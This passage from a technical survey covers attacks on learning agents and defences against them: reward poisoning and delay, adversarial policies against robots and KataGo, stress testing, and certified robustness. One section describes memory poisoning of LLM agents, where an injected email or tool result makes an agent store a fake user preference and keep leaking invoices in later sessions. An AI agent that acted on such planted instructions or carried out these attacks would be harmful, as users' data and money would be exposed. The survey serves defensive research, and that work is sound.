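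Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, ask how large the reward change δ must be for an attacker to impose a chosen policy. If no single change exceeds Δ, each Q-value eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value. The attacker therefore can't change the final policy if, in every state, the true Q-value of the best action exceeds that of the next best by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ). This condition serves as a robustness certificate, and it suggests designing rewards so that good actions are clearly better than bad ones.

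The certificate covers only small changes. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a row of five squares towards a goal with a reward of 1, and each move gives a reward of −0.1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the far end. With γ = 0.9, the agent is provably safe for Δ below 0.0069, and an attack provably exists for Δ above 0.132. Neither proof covers the range between these values, but attacks succeeded in experiments at Δ = 0.1.

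How quickly an attack succeeds depends on whether the attacker adapts. A non-adaptive attacker fixes a false reward for each state and action in advance, then waits for the agent to visit the targeted states. An adaptive attacker watches the agent's Q-table and changes rewards just enough to make the desired action look best. It also uses false rewards to lure the agent to the next targeted state.

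With a limit of 0.2, the non-adaptive attack left the agent off the target policy for 9,430 of 100,000 steps. A hand-designed adaptive attack needed only about 30 steps, but its limit was 1, so the difference can't be attributed to adapting alone. In a fairer comparison, both kinds of attacker had a limit of 2 on rows of 3 to 12 squares. The non-adaptive attacker's time grew exponentially with row length, while the adaptive attacker's grew only linearly. At a limit of 0.1, adapting brought no advantage. Knowing the agent's current state apparently helps only if the attacker can make large changes.

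Attacks can work without the strong assumption that the attacker can watch the Q-table. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who starts without knowing the environment or the learning algorithm and provably does nearly as well as a fully informed one. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made several deep-learning agents learn poor policies by changing rewards in a small fraction of training steps, again without knowing the algorithm or the environment's dynamics.

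### True rewards at the wrong time

An attacker can also mislead a learning agent by delaying rewards without changing their values. Suppose an agent alternates between action A, which earns a reward of 1, and action B, which earns 0. If every reward arrives one step late, the agent attributes A's rewards to B and concludes that B is better.

*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs. The attack is plausible against a robot that computes its own rewards from camera images, such as a car that scores how well it keeps to its lane. The attacker can read the learner's memory and delay rewards for a limited number of steps, but can't write new rewards.

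In tests on two Atari games, it was easier to make the agent learn to play badly than to make it learn particular actions. Sarkar and colleagues then added time stamps that expose any reward arriving out of order. The attacker could still drop or delay rewards while keeping their order, which was nearly as effective. In the example with A and B, the rewards also arrive in the right order.

A stronger check would tie each reward to the exact action that earned it. The learner would then have to wait for late rewards or discard them, and an attacker who can withhold rewards could still keep it from getting data about certain actions. Training with fixed delays, as in *RobustRLlib*, doesn't test the learner against an attacker who chooses which rewards to withhold.

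### Poisoned memory across sessions

Most language-model agents don't change their weights while they work, but many write notes after a session and retrieve the relevant ones in later sessions. Suppose an email claims that the user wants all invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context.

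The attack works only if the agent stores the text, retrieves it later and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage in *Hidden in Memory*, using documents designed to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence later actions. Later sessions did not include the document, so only the stored memory could affect them. In one setup, where a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded at all three stages in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversation tests, depending on the model.

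Those tests cover a later session, but not how the memory changes as the agent keeps working. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned tool result through sequences of up to 60 sessions. The attacker acted once, normally in the first session, and the agent then carried out ordinary tasks such as banking and travel booking. The table shows results, in per cent, for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. Another model had refined the attack text for each system, and all the tasks in a sequence came from the same domain.

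| Memory system | Attack worked in first session | Poison stored | Poison retrieved in later sessions | Attack worked in later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19 | 98 | 93 | 44 |
| Graphiti | 4 | 100 | 31 | 9 |
| Letta | 26 | 96 | 72 | 46 |
| Mem0 | 10 | 77 | 72 | 21 |
| Memora | 25 | 99 | 93 | 30 |

With every system, the attack worked more often in later sessions than in the session where the agent first read the text. A test that ended after the first session would have underestimated the attack's success rate. The unrefined attack texts worked less often in later sessions, so memory poisoning doesn't always become more effective after the first session.

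Storage is also a poor predictor of later harm. Graphiti stored the poison every time but retrieved it in less than a third of later sessions. It keeps a full record of each session but returns short facts extracted from that record. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts omitted the attacker's instruction.

Poisoned entries can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a false instruction may store a note about what it did, and that note then looks like an established practice. In 63% of the sessions where A-MEM retrieved poisoned entries, at least some of them were these later notes rather than the original.

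In sequences that mixed domains, the attack worked less often over time on four of the systems. On Letta its rate stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta keeps part of its memory in the context permanently. But when the agent started with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the attack on Letta never worked in a later session. On Memora it still worked at least once in 45% of runs, although in only 5% of later tasks. Starting with those conversations changed Letta from the most vulnerable system to the safest, so a test that starts with an empty memory can be misleading about an agent that has been in use for months.

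In the bandit example, untampered rewards eventually correct the false average, but nothing in these later sessions contradicts the stored instruction in the same way. Other memories may displace it from the search results, but it remains stored, and a suitable request could retrieve it.

### What the defences cost when the world really changes

A learner sees the same data whether the better option's average reward really falls from 0.6 to 0.3 or an attacker subtracts 0.3 from its rewards. No method that looks only at the rewards can tell the two apart. Suppose the other option averages 0.4. A learner that switches to it loses 0.2 per round if the drop was an attack, and one that stays loses 0.1 per round if the drop was real.

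**Robust estimates**, such as a median instead of an average, work when only a minority of the data is false. The attacker in the example altered only 0.4% of the 10,000 payments, but these included every payment the learner received from the better option, so the median would have been wrong too. Some robust algorithms instead allow for a stated amount of tampering. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) gives one for an attacker who secretly replaces the learner's chosen option with another. When the allowed amount of tampering is large, the guaranteed limit on the loss grows in proportion to it. The designer has to set this amount in advance, and the guarantee assumes that the true averages never change.

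Limiting the influence of each observation makes the learner harder to mislead but slower to adapt. Suppose the better option has given it 10,000 rewards averaging 0.6, and its rewards then fall to 0.3. The table compares an average of all rewards with an average that gives the newest reward a fixed weight of 1% (own calculation).

| | Average of all payments | Newest payment weighs 1% |
|---|---|---|
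| Payments before the learner switches | 20,000 | 110 |
| Learner's loss by then, if the fall is real | 2,000 | 11 |
| Total alteration, if an attacker causes the fall | 6,000 | 33 |

The plain average is well protected here only because the attack comes late. An attacker who starts in the first round needs just 12 units to mislead the learner for 10,000 rounds. The certificate for Q-learning involves a similar trade-off. It requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, which makes the agent respond more and more slowly to real changes.

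**Records of origin** could show that a supposed user preference came from a web page. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve stored entries without checking where they came from. Its six classes of attack succeeded about half the time on average, and existing defences against prompt injection didn't solve the problem. Filtering text when the agent stores it isn't enough either. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such filters did much worse against attacks that went beyond storing a plainly false entry, such as entries that stayed dormant until a later trigger.

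The record of an entry's origin has to stay attached when entries are summarised or merged, and it has to carry over to the notes an agent writes after acting on the entry. Otherwise the copies in A-MEM would look like the agent's own experience. The drawback is that an agent that distrusts everything from outside also distrusts documents that report real changes. If a supplier changes its bank account, for example, the agent keeps paying the old account until somebody confirms the new one.

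**Rollback** restores the memory or the model from before the attack. It works well in the bandit example, where restarting loses about 12 units and continuing loses about 100,000. But the defender has to notice the attack and know when it began, and rollback erases every real change the agent has learned about since then. Deleting only the original poisoned entry would preserve the rest of the memory, but it would miss any copies. With A-MEM, 13% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved only later copies. Neither method undoes actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an invoice.

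## What if the attacker acts in the world instead of on the input?

An attacker can harm an agent by changing what happens around it, without giving it false information as forged readings and poisoned memories do. A driver can brake hard in front of an automated car, and a trader can place real orders that show up in another trader's market data. In these tests, the attacker is another participant or controls a feature of the environment, such as where the players stand when a game begins. Only the rules of the game or the laws of physics restrict the attacker, so no perturbation limit applies.

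### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies that control simulated robots in two-player contests in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other contests are a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. The policies under attack had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

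The attacker could observe the policy's actions but not its weights. As in the SA-MDP, a policy that no longer changes is part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the attacker. Here the attacker's actions are movements of its own body instead of false observations. It received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the policies under attack.

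The trained blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo between two-legged robots, a wrestler that falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary wrestlers did.

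Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain these wins. An opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass.

### The runner that could not see its opponent

The blocker could have won by getting in the runner's way or by affecting what the runner saw. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

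| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Doesn't see its opponent | 78% | 1% or less |

The attacker used the same policy against both runners, so its success depended on the runner seeing it. The attack resembles an adversarial example in that the attacker had learned which positions of its own body would make the runner's network choose badly, but every observation was accurate.

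The test also shows that the games were winnable, since a runner with less information won almost all of them. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having more information, so the problem is how the policy uses its observations. Hiding the opponent is not a practical defence, though, because the blind runner lost 78% of its games against a normal blocker.

The attack was much less effective in sumo between four-legged robots, where the attacker's joint positions make up 15 of the numbers its opponent observes, compared with 24 for two-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that agents are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of their input. But four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

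Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. They lay down and tripped the runner, so unlike the first attacker, they needed physical contact.

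### Trapping the Go program KataGo

The robots played worse than people would, so stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, is far stronger than any human player. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

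In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against the Go program KataGo. Like any other player, the attackers could only place stones or pass. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They used the network in their own tree search to predict KataGo's replies, and they trained against increasingly strong versions of the program.

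Their first attack tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack won 99.9% of games and needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. After a simple rule let KataGo pass only when passing couldn't change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how this attacker wins. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and captures it. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

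| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Increasing this to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. At that setting, a move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

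Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but human amateurs beat it at Go. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

### Repairs and new attacks

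In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. A network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

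In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In the first, the program and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The second repair changed the type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which could explain why it misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so they trained a new Go program that uses one.

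| Program | New attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
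| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and plans to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture.

The table isn't a ranking of the repairs, because the attackers received different amounts of training. For example, the May 2024 version had trained on more ring positions than the December 2023 version but lost more often at 65,536 visits because it faced a different attacker.

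The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It had used less than 5% of the computing that went into all of the target program's training. Within the nine rounds, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. Blocking a known attack therefore takes much less computing than finding the next one.

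After nine rounds, the program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but lost to new ones whose rings differed only slightly. A person who can defend against one ring can defend against the others just as easily. The program seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning that any surrounded ring may be in danger. The transformer's losses show that convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses.

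*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs. In games that started with a ring already on the board, the original attacker won 23.91% against the mixed network and 70.44% against a convolutional network with the same number of layer blocks. However, nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and the other repairs failed only against attackers trained specifically to beat them.

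The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in an undated notice, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, that KataGo has now released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. The notice doesn't include results against ring attacks. KataGo's creator still counts circular groups among the weak points of Go programs in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

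### The most likely way to fail

Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited these weaknesses. Ordinary opponents rarely play in a way that exposes them. Aircraft and car designers worry more about failures that ordinary events could cause.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). The simulator contains random elements, such as pilots' manoeuvres. At each step t, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, and a model of normal behaviour gives its probability p(xₜ|sₜ) in the current state sₜ. The search then receives these rewards:

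- log p(xₜ|sₜ) at every step, which is close to 0 for likely disturbances and very negative for unlikely ones
- nothing further if the run ends in failure
- a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, which grows with the distance by which the system avoided one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the penalty is large enough, the sequence with the highest total is the most likely one that ends in failure. The distance in the penalty guides the search until it finds a failure.

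Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian if the pedestrian's deviations from the expected path add up to five standard deviations over five steps. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, a deviation of z standard deviations lowers the reward by z²/2. One jump of five standard deviations therefore lowers it by 12.5, while five deviations of one each lower it by a total of only 2.5. The drift is about 22,000 times as likely as the jump (own calculation), so the search selects the drift.

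Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search for failures controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it required no knowledge of how ACAS X works. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), they ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed.

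*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable than those tree search found, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator.

AST treats all collisions alike and looks for the most likely one. A search for the most harmful crash would instead select a high-speed collision, even if the pedestrian had to sprint into the road at exactly the wrong moment. Looking for the most likely collision helps a designer decide which accident to prevent first, but it can miss deliberate attacks. For example, the ring games would be extremely unlikely under a model of how people normally play Go, so a search for likely defeats might never have found them.

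Finding the most likely failure also doesn't measure how often the system fails. If that failure has a probability of one in a billion, but a million other failing sequences each have a probability of one in ten billion, the total probability of failure is about one in 10,000 (own calculation). All these probabilities depend on the model of normal behaviour, which is least reliable for rare events.

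### Could it happen, and could the agent have avoided it?

An engineer may dismiss a simulated crash because nobody would drive that way, or because no car could have avoided it. AST answers the first complaint as far as its probability model is accurate. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a simpler plausibility term, which needs no such model. An attacker that changes the environment receives the reward

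α · R_c − (1 − α) · R_p,

where R_p is the agent's reward and R_c is higher for smaller disturbances. At α = 0, the attacker cares only about doing harm, and a higher α keeps its disturbances smaller. Size is only a rough guide to plausibility, though. Small gusts of wind that reverse direction ten times a second are less realistic than one strong gust.

Schott, Hajri and Lamprier also propose a method that needs no trained attacker. It uses the gradient of the agent's value estimate to find a nearby state with a lower value, then puts the simulator into that state. Unlike the earlier attack that showed the agent a low-value observation, this one changes the agent's real situation. The new state has to be valid in the simulator, but it may be unreachable from the starting conditions. That may be acceptable in training, but a failure found this way doesn't show that the failure could happen.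 AST avoids this problem because it produces a complete sequence of events from the starting conditions.

The second complaint is harder to answer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso and colleagues found that AST tends to produce crashes the car couldn't have avoided and to keep finding the same kinds of failure. They changed the reward to favour crashes in which the car broke formal rules for safe driving, and to favour failures unlike those already found.

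A tester can also check whether another policy succeeds in the same scenario. If TCAS prevents a collision that ACAS X doesn't, the collision was avoidable. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), builds this check into its search for game settings in which a policy plays badly, and does so without training an opponent. It scores each setting by regret, the gap between the tested policy's result and that of a better policy in the same setting. A setting in which every policy loses has no regret, so the search does not favor it.

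Such checks can prove that a failure was avoidable, but not that it was unavoidable, because an untested policy might have succeeded. The comparison policy should also receive only the information that the tested agent had. A driving policy that is told in advance which pedestrian will step out can brake early, but the tested agent may have no reason to brake if it detects only people waiting at the kerb.

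The result of the comparison also depends on where it starts. One second before impact, a crash may be unavoidable, but a car that had approached the crosswalk more slowly might have stopped in time. A car that always drives very slowly would avoid nearly every such crash, so testers should also run the comparison policy in ordinary traffic. The blind runner beat the attacker but lost most of its games against a normal blocker. Its wins proved that the attacker's games were winnable, but not that one policy could beat both opponents.

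Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best driving policy may be exploitable, because road users depend on one another's cooperation. A car may be unable to avoid another driver who is determined to hit it. A tester who wants to find the car's own mistakes therefore has to restrict the other drivers, for example by making them obey traffic laws.

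## Do defences and guarantees for classifiers carry over to a stream?

A designer who wants a policy to withstand false observations can start from the defences for image classifiers. The best known is adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the training images and trains the network on the altered versions with their correct labels. The obvious equivalent for a policy is to attack its observations while it learns, but this has often failed.

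### Training on attacked observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO while attacking half of all training steps. Without an attack, the Hopper policy earned a reward of 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training, and the Walker2d policy earned −11, compared with 4,620. Atari agents lost less performance but gained no protection. A Pong agent trained on attacked frames scored 10 without an attack and −21, the lowest possible score, under attack.

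An altered picture of a panda keeps its label, so a classifier can be trained on the altered picture with that label. A learning agent is not told the right action. It has to find out which actions earn reward, and an attack during training spoils the experience it learns from. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues name two related difficulties: the agent must work out which action earned a reward, and its training data change as its behaviour changes.

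The collapse doesn't always happen. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021, the adversarially trained Hopper agent earned a respectable 2,755 without an attack. But under the strongest attack it earned 291, while an ordinary agent earned 636. One likely reason is that the training used the weak attack that shows the agent low-value observations.

### Penalising changes in behaviour

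Zhang and colleagues' alternative in 2020 was to let the agent learn from true observations and add a penalty to its training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σ over visited states s of [max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))].

As before, B(s) is the set of allowed observations. D measures how far the action probabilities shift, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is based on the paper's bound on the lost return, which shrinks as the largest such shift shrinks. For a DQN, the penalty compares Q-values instead. It grows when some allowed observation gives another action a higher Q-value than the action the agent prefers in s, and it stops shrinking once the preferred action's Q-value is highest by a small margin on every allowed observation.

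An ordinary gradient search for the worst ŝ would never leave its starting point, the true observation, because D is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is therefore also zero. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or computed an upper bound on D that holds for all of B(s). The bound may exceed the true maximum of D, but it accounts for every attack within B(s).

The table shows average returns without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The penalised policies in it used the noisy search.

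| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half of training steps attacked | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

The penalty worked even better on Atari games, where the policy more closely resembles a classifier. Under attacks that could change each pixel by at most one 8-bit step, the agent penalised using the upper-bound method kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong and scored 1,232 in BankHeist, where an ordinary DQN scored 56.

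A policy that changes little between neighbouring observations may also react too little when the true state changes. In the 2021 comparison, the penalised policy's return on the robot HalfCheetah was 3,632 without an attack, about half the ordinary policy's 7,117. Raising κ doesn't solve this, since the return without an attack on Hopper fell to 1,436 at the highest setting tested.

### Training against a learning attacker

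The penalty makes the network steadier, but it doesn't teach the agent to act cautiously when its observations may be false. On the grid with traps, where the policy was a table, there was no network to steady. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses this weakness. Each round has two halves:

1. The agent's policy stays fixed while the attacker plays episodes against it and learns to lower its return.
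2. The attacker stays fixed while the agent learns from episodes in which it sees only the altered observations.

In one version the policy is an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, so it can use earlier observations to judge the current one. Another version combines the LSTM with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each combination of robot and method, attacked them all and reported the agent with median robustness. The table shows that agent's return under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

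| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Penalty only | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The paper reports that ATLA without memory beats the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but its own figures show the penalty doing better. ATLA beat the penalty on those two robots only with memory, and on Ant it did badly without the penalty. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, so the attacker has a lot to learn. An agent that trains against a poor attacker learns little about defending itself, whereas the penalty doesn't depend on how well an attacker has learned.

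The combination did best on all four robots, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that a network's errors in processing its input and a poor policy are separate problems. On HalfCheetah, it also reduced the reward earned without an attack by less than the penalty alone did, to 6,157.

### Weighing mistakes by their cost

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't punish every change of action equally. Their method, RADIAL, calculates the range of Q-values that the network could give each action over all allowed observations. If the range of the best action lies entirely above the others, no attack within the limit can change the agent's choice. Otherwise, the training loss for each alternative action y is

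[Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)] · max(0, highest Q for y − lowest Q for a + margin),

where a is the action taken, the margin is half the first bracket, and the loss is zero if y looks at least as good as a.

Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 10 and a range from 8 to 12, while "down" has a Q-value of 6 and a range from 4 to 9. The Q-values differ by 4, and the overlap plus a margin of 2 is 9 − 8 + 2 = 3, so the loss is 4 × 3 = 12. "Stay", with a Q-value of 9.9 and the same range as "up", adds only about 0.4 to the loss, although its range overlaps much more. Confusing "up" with "stay" hardly matters because both lead to nearly the same return.

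Oikarinen and colleagues trained DQN agents to resist changes of up to 1/255, which is one step on an 8-bit scale, and also attacked them with larger changes. "Penalty" refers to the 2020 method.

| Game | Method | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Penalty | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | Penalty | 30 | 30 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
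| RoadRunner | Penalty | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

The two methods are nearly equal at the training limit, apart from a modest difference on Freeway. The large gaps appear beyond that limit. RADIAL's protection also carried over to game levels the agent hadn't seen. On new levels of Fruitbot, a RADIAL agent scored 25.8 at 5/255, while an ordinary one scored 8.5. On Jumper, however, with no attack, training with RADIAL lowered the score on familiar levels from 8.7 to 6.6.

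### Attacks the agents had not trained against

A larger version of a familiar attack is a fairly mild test. The attacks in the RADIAL table try only to change the agent's action, and some of them raised the score. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also ran a harsher test, in which at each step the agent takes the worst-rated action that its calculated ranges don't rule out. At 1/255, the RADIAL agent still scored 45,770 on RoadRunner, but the penalised agent fell from 44,300 under the ordinary attack to 0. The ranges can include actions that no real attack could cause, so the 0 doesn't prove that a real attack could lower the score that far, but it does show that scoring 44,300 under the ordinary attack guarantees little about other attacks.

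Tests against attackers that learn over whole episodes provide more direct evidence. The penalised Ant policy had a return of 3,412 under the strongest older attack but only 2,511 under Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, and PA-AD made a penalised policy's return negative.

The 2026 results are mixed. In *RobustRLlib*, training against altered observations also helped against disturbed actions. But training in disturbed environments didn't prepare phone agents for freezes and loops. Similarly, repairs to KataGo didn't stop new attacks.

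### Filtering the observations

Another defence cleans or rejects the policy's inputs without changing the policy. In a stream, this filter can also use earlier observations and the agent's actions.

Suppose the heating controller keeps a running estimate of the room's temperature. Each minute it adds 0.05 degrees if the boiler was on, or subtracts 0.05 if it was off, and then moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new reading. A single reading forged half a degree low now shifts the estimate by only 0.05 degrees, and random errors mostly cancel. The controller also raises an alarm if a reading differs from the expected temperature by more than 0.3 degrees, so a half-degree bias that begins suddenly would trigger it.

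An attacker who knows about the filter can introduce the bias slowly. If the forged error grows by 0.01 degrees a minute, each reading differs from the expected one by at most 0.1 degrees and the alarm does not go off. After five hours the estimate is about 2.9 degrees too low, and the room is too warm by the same amount (own calculation, ignoring random errors). The readings still respond correctly to the boiler. A second alarm that averages the differences over an hour would catch this drift, and the attacker would then have to introduce the bias even more slowly.

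A filter that reads sequences can limit how fast an attacker does harm, which helps a lot in a short episode but less in a long one. It can't detect a perfect illusory attack, because the forged sequence follows the environment's rules. Testers should let the attacker adapt to any filter. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a study that broke 13 published defences for image classifiers this way.

### Why a certificate can't simply be repeated

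All these defences could fail against an untried attack, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its limits. A common way to certify a classifier is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the most common answer if the majority is large enough.

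*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) explains why adding noise to every observation doesn't extend this proof to an episode. The proof compares two clouds of the same shape, one shifted from the other. In an episode, the agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation. The attacker could, for example, push the second observation up if the agent went left and down if it went right. The second shift then depends on the noise in the first observation, so over both steps the attacked cloud has a different shape from the original and the proof no longer applies.

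A guarantee for each step also gives little information about the return if it doesn't hold at every step. If it holds at 99 steps and fails at one, a wrong action at that step might still end the episode.

### A bound on the whole episode

Policy smoothing, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, avoids both problems by certifying the return directly. The agent adds fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each observation and acts on the result. The attacker may divide its changes among the steps however it likes and react to everything that has happened, as long as

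√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖δₜ‖ is the length of the change at step t, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the agent reaches some target return with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack

probability of reaching the target ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Kumar and colleagues prove the bound by showing that, in the worst case, an attacker that reacts can do no more harm than one that uses all of B on one number in the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which the attacker does exactly as much harm as the bound allows, so no better general bound exists.

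Suppose an agent wins 99% of one-point rounds of Pong despite its own noise. Against any attack of total size B = σ, it is then guaranteed to win at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%, of rounds, even if the attack waits for the critical moment. The guarantee falls to 63% for B = 2σ and 25% for B = 3σ (own calculation).

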